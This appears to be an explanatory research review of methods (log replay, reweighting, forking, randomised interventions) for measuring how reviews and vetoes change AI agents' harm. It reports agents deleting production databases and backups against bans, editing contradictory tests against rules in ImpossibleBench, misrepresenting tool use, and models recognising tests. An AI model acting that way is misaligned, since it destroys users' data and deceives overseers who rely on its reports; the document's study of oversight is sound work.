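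Logs of guided runs do contain steps taken after vetoes. But they record only one continuation of each veto, and only for vetoes a reviewer chose to make. An agent replaying such a log soon departs from it too.

### How quickly a run leaves its log

Suppose an agent chooses the logged action with probability 0.9 at each step. The probability that it is still following the log after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which is 12% after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50. On average, it matches nine steps before the first mismatch. For half of all runs to stay on the log for 50 steps, the agent would have to match each step with probability 0.986.

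Real agents don't diverge at a constant rate. In Yagubyan's tests, most first divergences came within two steps. An exact comparison also counts harmless differences as divergences, such as two commands that list the same folder in a different order, so an experimenter may want to treat equivalent calls as matches.

Runs that stay on the log contain only valid observations, but they are also the runs in which the agent kept doing what the logged agent did. An experimenter who gives agents some advice and analyses only these runs will therefore tend to find that the advice changed nothing.

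*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) compares replay with live forks. Some systems switch between language models during a task to save money, and developers evaluate them by inserting another model's recorded outputs into a log. Gonuguntla forked coding agents partway through software tasks, rebuilt the environment and continued with a different model. Control forks continued with the original model to show how much the runs varied without a switch.

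Replay gave the wrong answer for every outcome related to success. The code changes it predicted had a similarity of only 0.00 to 0.11 to those the agents actually made. Changing the model affects every later decision, so it is a harsher test of replay than a single veto. Runs diverged less when the fork came later, perhaps because they had fewer steps left.

### Reweighting logged runs

Instead of replaying the logs, an experimenter can keep the logged runs and their outcomes, but count some runs more heavily than others. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to ask before deleting, a logged run in which the old agent asked counts double. This method is called importance sampling. Run i, with actions a₁ to a_T and histories h₁ to h_T, receives the weight

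w_i = [π_new(a₁ | h₁) / π_log(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | h_T) / π_log(a_T | h_T)]

Here π_log is the probability that the logged agent chose the action, and π_new is the probability that the new agent would choose it after the same history. The estimated harm for the new agent is the average of w_i × Y_i over all logged runs, where Y_i is the harm in run i. The environment's probabilities cancel out of w_i because they are the same for both agents.

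The method works well for one or two decisions. Over many steps, the ratios multiply and the weights become extremely uneven. Suppose the logged agent chose a cautious option half the time at each step, while the new agent would choose it 90% of the time. A cautious step multiplies the weight by 1.8 and an incautious one by 0.2. A typical run of 20 steps contains ten of each, so its weight is about 0.00004. A run with 20 cautious steps has a weight of about 127,000, but only about one in a million logged runs is like that. The average weight is 1 in theory, but in any collection of realistic size almost all the weights will be close to zero.

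The next table shows the number of equally weighted runs equivalent to 1,000 logs, using the usual approximation of dividing the number of logs by the expected squared weight.

| Steps per run | New agent cautious 60% of the time | New agent cautious 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 610 |
| 10 | 676 | 7 |
| 50 | 141 | fewer than 1 |
| 200 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of logs needed can double with every additional step, even with a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights to make them less extreme. Another variant weights each step's outcome only by the ratios up to that step. But *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019)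 shows that this doesn't always reduce the variance in runs of limited length.

For this reason, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies weights only to single turns and makes no claim about the long-term value of a coaching policy. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids weights by learning a simulator from the logs. The simulator can generate new runs, but its predictions for states that no logged agent visited are guesses.

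Reweighting also has a problem with vetoes. Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 unguided logs and wants to estimate the harm under a rule that the overseer vetoes every deletion. The agent deleted something in 600 of the logs. Those runs would be impossible under the rule, so they have a weight of zero. The other 400 contain no deletion, and each has a weight of 1. The estimate therefore uses only runs in which the rule would never have applied.

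The usual warning sign, a small effective sample size, is also absent, because all 400 runs have equal weight. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) makes the general point that a large effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the logs cover what the new policy would do.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) regenerated one step of logged conversations to predict how often a new model would misbehave after its release. Their study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut conversations with an earlier model just after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. Another model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving users about the use of a tool.

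The simulation was good at predicting which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate changed at least 1.5-fold after the release. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's standard tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In three of the standard tests' six misses, neither model had given an unsafe response, so the tests predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard tests in 16.

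The simulation was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The largest error was for cases in which the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues also examined two sources of error. GPT-5.4 was continuing conversations that an older model had shaped, and the simulated environment differed from the real one. To separate the two, they also had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations from after the release. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real one, no forecast would have been wrong by more than about 2.5-fold. For chat at least, continuing another model's conversations added limited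 error.

Real histories also make a test harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of standard evaluation. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. This matters for research on harm because an agent that recognises a test may behave more carefully than usual.

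Resampling a single step is enough to measure how often an agent causes harm in one response, such as a hateful reply. It may not be enough for harm that takes several steps, such as destroying another team's backups after a veto, because each step depends on what the agent finds. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but this is little evidence about harm that develops over a long task.

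### Simulated answers to tool calls

Replaying an agent that uses tools requires results for its tool calls as well as a recorded conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the results. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's employees.

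The simulating model had four resources. It could consult the original run and reuse the recorded result when the agent made an identical call. It had a copy of the code from the time of the run, where it could execute commands that needed no network. It could also search a database of past tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to network services.

The researchers tested realism by showing a judge model a real and a simulated continuation and asking it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so another judge might pick the real one more often.

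A simulator's results can be realistic but false. If a vetoed agent opens a directory that no log covers, the simulator can write a convincing listing, but it can't determine whether the real backups carry a warning. In the earlier example, agents deleted unmarked folders more than three times as often as marked ones, so whether the simulated listing includes a warning could greatly change the measured harm. The original run also becomes less useful as the new model departs from it, as Williams and colleagues note, and a veto makes such a departure more likely.

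### Rebuilding the state and going live

These problems shrink when the experimenter uses the log only to reach the fork. *ControlScope* (2026) repeats the recorded actions in an isolated workspace and compares the calls, results and final files with the record. After the fork, each branch receives observations that result from its own actions.

When the original workspace no longer exists, *Trace2Eval* (2026) infers its contents from the log, repeats the tool calls and scores how well each result matches the recorded one. The average score can hide an important mismatch among many correct results. Even perfect agreement covers only the parts of the workspace that the logged agent looked at. If that agent never opened the backups, the inferred workspace may not contain any, so a vetoed agent couldn't destroy them in the replay. The experimenter therefore needs a copy of the original files,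 or at least of everything a vetoed agent might reach.

*StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to create training examples for a model that supervises data-analysis agents. The researchers start from a recorded successful run, and every call by the agent and the supervisor must match the record up to a chosen step. Any mismatch invalidates the branch, because it no longer shares its prefix with the original run. At the chosen step, they replace the agent's action with a prepared mistake, then either let both models continue live or prescribe part of the repair.

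Experimenters measuring harm could adopt this rule, since it rejects a prefix before anyone knows how the branches end. They should report how many prefixes they rejected, because runs that rely on services that change will fail the check more often. But Liao and colleagues also discard branches in which the agent doesn't complete the task. This is reasonable for training examples, but in a study of vetoes it would remove branches in which the agent never finished because it had strayed from the task and done damage.

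The environment in the document-deletion study, *Bridge Evidence*, was easier to rebuild because searching a Wikipedia index doesn't change the index. The agent answered 1,000 questions that each required facts from several articles. The researchers deleted one document at a time, 23,322 times in all, and reused the logged steps before each deletion. For each deletion, they combined the changes in the answer, the next search and the number of turns into one score.

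For one question, the agent had to find the political party of a governor of Hawaii. An early document gave the governor's name but not her party. The document was no help by itself, but the agent needed the name for its next search. According to the study, 35.7% of the documents were useless by themselves but helpful to the agent. The correlation between a document's usefulness by itself and its usefulness to the agent was almost zero (−0.026).

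These results are less certain than the number of deletions suggests. On average, deleting a document helped the agent slightly, so the deletions that hurt it were offset by others that helped. Some documents may have been misleading, but chance differences between runs would also produce gains and losses that cancel out, and would push the correlation towards zero. The study had no placebo branch to measure these differences.

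### Rebuilding incidents without the hazard

Outsiders rarely have logs of real incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) works from public reports instead. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses language-model agents to rebuild each incident offline, once with the hazard reported as the cause and once without it.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database while changes were banned. According to the report, the cause was that development work and the live site shared a database. In the rebuilt version of the incident, an agent has to fix a bug, and running the usual tests erases production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Agents based on five current models erased the records in about half of the sessions where the tests could do so, and in none of the 15 control sessions.

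Wang and colleagues define the effect for a model M as

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where h is the reported harm, H is the hazard, and "do" means that the experimenter decides whether the hazard is present.

This differs from the effect a fork measures. The two versions of the Replit incident have different databases, and agents run through each version from the beginning, so comparing them shows whether the shared database causes the loss. A fork would keep the shared database in both branches and veto the test command in one, to show whether the veto prevents the loss and what the agent does instead.

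The control also can't show harm caused by a detour. Wang and colleagues require that no behaviour in the control can produce the reported harm, so the control's harm rate is close to zero by design, and the measured effect nearly equals the harm rate with the hazard present. If an agent avoided the tests but damaged something else, a check for missing production records would not detect that damage.

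ROGUE-AI produced 108 replications of 96 incidents, and 96 of the 108 replications (89%) reproduced the harm, meaning that it occurred in at least one session with the hazard. The five models in the main runs reproduced 57. Older or weaker models reproduced another 23, and the last 16 succeeded after changes such as allowing more turns or adding a product detail missing from the report. In the main runs, the difference from the control was statistically significant for 32 replications. Most of the reported causes can therefore produce the harm in some agent, but these results don't show that they usually do.

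Across the main runs, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. Much of this harm was unrequested, which is the kind that concerns a reviewer of ordinary tasks. Of the 72 real-world incidents that caused harm, 62 involved no attacker.

Wang and colleagues also cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times with the history unchanged and five times under each of several edits. An edit counted as removing a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap, and a neutral note of the same length did not have that effect. At least one edit met this test in 118 of the 208 sessions. The most common successful edits were removing the task's request for the harmful step or its pressure to take it, which worked in 63 sessions,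 and warning the agent about a hazard it had not seen, which worked in 53.

With five repeats, an edit satisfies this rule only if harmful choices drop from five to none, so the rule probably misses some real causes. It also affects the 42 sessions in which the agent supposedly saw the hazard and acted anyway. Some of these had only four harmful choices out of five, so no edit could have passed.

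Rerunning one step doesn't show whether the agent would have caused the same harm a few steps later, so Wang and colleagues ran whole sessions with a warning after every tool result. They used replications in which a model had usually caused harm. Without the warning, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. When the warning named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models did so in at most 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, the models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions, so the warning's content made the difference rather than the interruption.

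## Randomising interventions inside live runs instead of forking

Forking requires an environment that can be restored, and a log stops being useful for replay once the agent departs from it. An experimenter can avoid both problems by randomising interventions during live runs. Whenever a run reaches an eligible step, such as a proposed tool call, the experimenter randomly chooses whether to intervene, then lets the run continue. No single run shows both outcomes, but over many runs the steps chosen for intervention are like the others on average, because they were chosen at random.

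### Origins in health research

Health researchers call this design a micro-randomised trial. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing experimental designs for digital health programmes, gives an example in which participants receive a supportive prompt with probability 0.5 each time they report how strong their urge to smoke is. The researchers then check for a lapse in the next three hours. Participants never get a prompt while driving, so those moments are not eligible for randomisation. The trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, could randomise each participant up to 210 times in 42 days, according to *Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions*.

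In *Discussion of 'Estimating time-varying causal excursion effect in mobile health'*, Guo, Richardson and Robins (2021) classify these trials as sequentially randomised experiments, which Robins described in 1986. In such an experiment, the chance of treatment at each point is known and may depend on everything recorded so far.

The number of random draws need not be fixed in advance. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), psychotherapy students got one of four randomly chosen follow-ups after each practice session. Some students had more draws than others because they decided when to practise. Agent runs also vary in their number of eligible steps, and an intervention can change that number.

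### A random draw at every proposal

Sawarni and colleagues applied the design to agents. At each eligible point, the harness records the history and the agent's proposed action, then intervenes with probability 1/2. The agent continues, and the harness randomises again at the next eligible point. The researchers measure the outcome once, at the end of the run.

The method rests on four assumptions:

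- the recorded outcome is the one that the assigned interventions produce
- given the history, the draw is unrelated to how the run would turn out under either choice
- every choice that the analysis needs has some chance of occurring
- runs do not affect one another

The random draw guarantees the second. The last can fail when agents share a server, because one agent may delete a folder that another would have found.

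### From random draws to an effect

The simplest effect to estimate is that of intervening now while later draws stay random. For a group of similar points, such as all proposed deletions, one could subtract the average outcome without an intervention from the average outcome with one. Sawarni and colleagues reduce the noise by also predicting each outcome from the history. Each point gets a score:

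D = m(h, 1) − m(h, 0) + (A/e) × (Y − m(h, 1)) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e)) × (Y − m(h, 0))

Here A is 1 if the draw led to an intervention and 0 otherwise, e is the probability of intervening, and Y is the actual outcome. The predicted outcomes with and without an intervention are m(h, 1) and m(h, 0). The estimated effect is the average score over the group. This method is called augmented inverse probability weighting.

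The estimate stays correct on average even if the predictions are wrong. Suppose the model predicts 0.3 harms after a veto and 0.5 after permission, but the true averages are 0.4 and 0.5. The predicted effect is −0.2. With e = 1/2, the vetoed points have an average score of −0.2 + 2 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0, and the permitted points have an average score of −0.2. The two average to −0.1, the true effect. The researchers fit each run's predictions on other runs so that its own outcome doesn't influence them. They also calculate the uncertainty from whole runs, because all the points in a run share one outcome.

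A harder quantity is the effect of an intervention that nobody follows with another. In the data, random interventions do follow, so their effects have to be removed. Sawarni and colleagues use a method called g-estimation:

1. Assume that the effect at a point is a weighted sum of recorded features, b(h) = f(h)·β. The features f(h) might include the proposed tool and whether an earlier call failed.
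2. For each point t, subtract the effects of all later interventions from the outcome: Y − Σ A_j f(H_j)·β, where j runs over the later points.
3. Subtract the effect of the current intervention, A_t f(H_t)·β, as well.
4. Choose β so that what remains is unrelated to the draw at t.

For example, if a veto at the last step lowers harm by 0.3 on average, a run that ended without harm after such a veto gets a corrected harm of 0.3. A single run can't have 0.3 harms, but the average over many runs is right if the formula for b(h) is right. If the formula is wrong, the average can be wrong however many runs there are.

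To estimate the value V of a standing rule π, they start from the average outcome of the randomised runs and correct it wherever the draw and the rule disagree:

V(π) = E[Y + Σ (π(H_t) − A_t) × b(H_t; π)]

Here π(H_t) is 1 if the rule would intervene at point t, and b(H_t; π) is the effect of intervening there when later interventions follow the rule. The formula adds this effect where only the rule would have intervened and subtracts it where only the random draw did. Subtracting the value of never intervening from the result gives the gain from the rule.

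In *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, Qian (2025) is sceptical of such models for trials with hundreds of decision points. Without strong assumptions about how people change over time, the models contain more unknown quantities than the data can determine. He therefore estimates only the effect of a treatment when later treatments remain random.

### What the trials of review found

In two of the three trials, the intervention was a review by GPT-6 Luna, which could approve or replace the agent's proposed tool calls. The agents used GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5.

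In τ-bench Retail, a simulated shop, the agents handled customers' orders. Each agent attempted each of 228 tasks ten times, for 2,280 runs per agent. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls made success more likely, whether the calls only read data or changed it. The confidence intervals for this effect were above zero for cancelling orders and changing items, but included zero for changing payments and looking up products. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read-only calls had an average effect close to zero, although reviewing requests for account details helped.

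ToolSandbox simulates a phone and gives partial credit for incomplete tasks. Over 3,096 runs with GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls related to time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in this group, which turns a date into a timestamp, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). That result is tentative because the study reports 49 groups, and two or three of their intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if review had no effect. For a rarely used tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes, the interval extended from substantial harm to substantial benefit.

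*The Intervention Paradox* (2026) found that acting on a critic model's warnings can disrupt runs that would have succeeded. It reports that these interventions lowered success by 0 to 26 percentage points on tasks that agents usually complete, and raised it by 2.8 points in ALFWorld, where agents often fail.

When reviewers approve nearly everything, randomising whether a refusal takes effect requires far fewer proposals than randomising whether the reviewer sees the prompt. Anthropic's users, for example, approve 97% of permission prompts. At that rate, if each refusal prevented 0.2 harms, showing the prompt would prevent only 0.006 on average. If harm had a variance of 0.25, an experimenter who randomised whether to show the prompt would need about 111,000 proposals for a standard error half the size of the effect. If the reviewer instead judged every proposal and the experimenter randomised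 only whether refusals took effect, the same relative precision would require about 100 refusals, which would arise from about 3,300 proposals.

### Bad advice after a failed attempt

The third trial measured rule-breaking instead of success. In ImpossibleBench, an agent based on Qwen3.5 Flash worked on programming problems, half of which had contradictory tests that no honest solution could pass. The agent could report the contradiction but was not allowed to edit the tests. After each of its first five failed submissions, it received either a neutral note or one that encouraged it to break this rule. The analysis covers 1,218 runs.

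| When the agent received the note | Increase in violations (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failed attempt | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| With fewer than half of the tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| With at least 80% but not all tests passing | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The notes had a larger effect at the fifth attempt than at the first, but the difference could be due to chance and doesn't establish that agents become easier to mislead as their attempts run out. The two attempts also involve different sets of runs. A run ends when the agent succeeds, reports the contradiction or breaks the rule, so only agents that had done none of these received a fifth note. The early effect may also be smaller because later notes could have led to the same violation anyway.

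None of the three trials counted side effects. The first two scored the task, and in ImpossibleBench the notes themselves encouraged the violations.

### How the opportunity problem returns

When an agent proposes to delete a backup and a random draw decides whether to veto it, the comparison is fair, because the draw comes after the agent has reached the backup. The difficulty lies in averaging over such points. The average effect for a group G is

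τ(G) = E[sum of the effects at points in G] / E[number of points in G]

where both expectations are over the randomised runs. Runs that reach many such points count more, and earlier interventions influence which runs those are.

In the constructed server example, suppose a random draw decides whether the first deletion is vetoed or permitted in each of 100 runs. The 50 vetoed runs then reach 45 high-risk opportunities on average, and the 50 permitted runs reach 5. An average effect over these opportunities mostly describes agents that have already been refused once, and a company that doesn't yet supervise its agents has none of those. If a refusal makes agents cautious, a second veto may do little in the trial, while a first veto at the same backups would prevent a lot.

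Guo and colleagues show that such an average can even change sign. In their example, translated into vetoes, harm occurs in 25% of runs if the second step is not vetoed, whether or not the first step was. If the second step is vetoed, harm falls to 9% in runs without a veto at the first step but rises to 68% in runs with one. A team that vetoes the first step in 10% of runs will find that vetoing the second step lowers harm from 25% to 15%. If the team then starts vetoing the first step in half of its runs, vetoing the second step will raise harm from 25% to 39%, because more runs now have an earlier veto, even though the effects with and without an earlier veto have not changed.

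*Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) suggests using averages of this kind to improve a trial's treatment rule. Guo and colleagues doubt that this works in practice, for the reason their example shows. Estimating the effect separately for each history solves the problem in their example, but long histories rarely repeat, so an experimenter must group or model them.

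The effect of a veto also depends on the random vetoes that come after it. In the server example, a veto at the fork prevents 0.4 harms immediately and adds 0.2 later. If the experimenter keeps vetoing at random and blocks a share p of the later harms without causing new detours, the effect of the first veto is −0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − p), which is −0.22 for p = 0.1 and −0.30 for p = 0.5. Qian derives a similar dependence for treatments that change whether a person is eligible for later treatments.

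### Why long unguided runs are rare

If a run has ten eligible points and a 1/2 probability of intervention at each, the chance that it gets no intervention is 1 in 1,024, so about two of 2,280 such runs would be unguided. With 20 points, the chance is about one in a million. Reweighting these few runs would fail for the same reason as in long logs, so Sawarni and colleagues have to rely on the model behind g-estimation.

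They checked it in the simulated shop with GPT-5 nano. For each of nine standing rules, such as reviewing every request for order details, they ran the agent 456 times under the rule and compared the result with the estimate from the randomised runs. Both methods showed a gain for all nine rules. The direct estimate fell within the confidence interval from the randomised runs for eight rules, and the two methods' intervals overlapped for all nine. This is encouraging, but intervals can overlap even when the effects differ considerably, and the check covered only one small model in one environment. Testing the nine rules directly took 4,104 runs, while the 2,280 randomised runs were enough to estimate the effects of all nine rules and of single reviews.

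An experimenter could also intervene less often. With a probability of 0.1 at each of ten points, 35% of runs would be unguided. But fewer points would then receive an intervention, so estimating its effect with the same precision would take about 2.8 times as many points. A simpler solution is to set aside a random share of runs in which nobody intervenes. The experimenter can then measure the harm from unguided agents directly, without a statistical model.

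### Choosing between forking and randomising

| | Forking | Randomising live runs |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Must be restorable | Need not be restorable |
| Effect measured | At one prefix, or averaged over chosen prefixes | Averaged over the points that the trial reached |
| Oversight after the intervention | Set by the experimenter | Random, unless a model removes its effects |
| Use with real people | Only with stand-ins after the fork | Possible |
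| Main assumptions | Faithful restoration and realistic stand-ins | Independent runs and, for standing rules, a correct model of the effects |

Which design takes less compute depends on how many kinds of step the experimenter wants to study. In the earlier forking example, the variance of harm within prefixes is 0.2, the variance of the effect is 0.04, and generating a prefix takes as much compute as five continuations. Forking 500 prefixes once into each branch is then equivalent to running 3,500 continuations and gives a standard error of 0.030. If average harm also varies between prefixes with a variance of 0.05, a randomised trial needs about 1,140 runs for the same precision, equivalent to 6,800 continuations. Even perfect predictions from the history would only reduce this to about 955 runs, because each run shows just one of the two outcomes.

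If every run contains ten kinds of step worth studying, the randomised trial becomes the method that needs less compute. It can use the same runs for all ten, but forking each run at ten places raises the compute needed to about 12,500 continuations, assuming they are all equally long.

Forking can also show more about individual runs. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, the agent always chose the most likely token, so the researchers could compare its branches as a pair and tell which tasks a fresh observation caused to succeed and which it caused to fail. A randomised trial measures only the net effect.

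The main advantage of randomising is that it can use real work, with real colleagues answering the agent's messages. Arena, a company that ranks AI models from people's use of them, already assigns a model at random to each session with its agents. In one week it recorded 128,244 sessions with about two million tool calls. A trial that decided at random whether to intervene at each tool call would have far more random draws than sessions, but almost every long session would contain at least one intervention.

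Real work also limits what an experimenter may randomise, because a draw that lets an agent delete a company's only backup causes a real loss. The experimenter can exclude such actions from randomisation, as the smoking trial did with driving, but then learns nothing about the vetoes that matter most. Unequal probabilities are a compromise. If the experimenter vetoes risky proposals 95% of the time and permits 5%, each permitted proposal gets a weight of 20, so the estimate is noisy, and some harm still occurs. For the most dangerous actions, a fork in a sandbox is the only acceptable way to see what would have happened.

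### Forking a sample of the randomised points

The check in the simulated shop compared a model with complete new runs, not with forks, so it doesn't show whether randomising and forking agree at the same steps. An experimenter could test this by combining the two designs. During a randomised trial, the harness would save snapshots at a random sample of eligible points, before the draw decides whether to intervene. The experimenter would later restore each snapshot in a sandbox and run it several times with the intervention and several times without.

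Three kinds of continuation are useful:

- **Later interventions stay random.** The average effect should match the trial's estimate for the same group of points. A difference larger than chance would explain suggests a faulty restoration or unrealistic stand-ins.
- **Nobody intervenes again.** These continuations show directly what g-estimation has to infer, so they test its model.
- **A standing rule applies from the fork on.** The experimenter can see how the rule works after that point, although the prefix still comes from a randomised run.

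The sample of saved prefixes can be small. If 1,000 runs have ten eligible points each, saving 2% of those points gives about 200 prefixes. With five continuations per branch and the variances used above, the standard error from the forks is about 0.025, if the prefixes are independent.

To learn about agents that have had no guidance so far, the experimenter should sample more heavily from the start of the runs. At the first eligible point, no agent has received an intervention. If the probability of intervening is 1/2 at each point and interventions don't affect which runs reach later points, half of the runs that reach the second point have had no earlier intervention, compared with only about one in 500 of those that reach the tenth. To study late steps of unguided work, the experimenter can instead take snapshots from the runs set aside without interventions.
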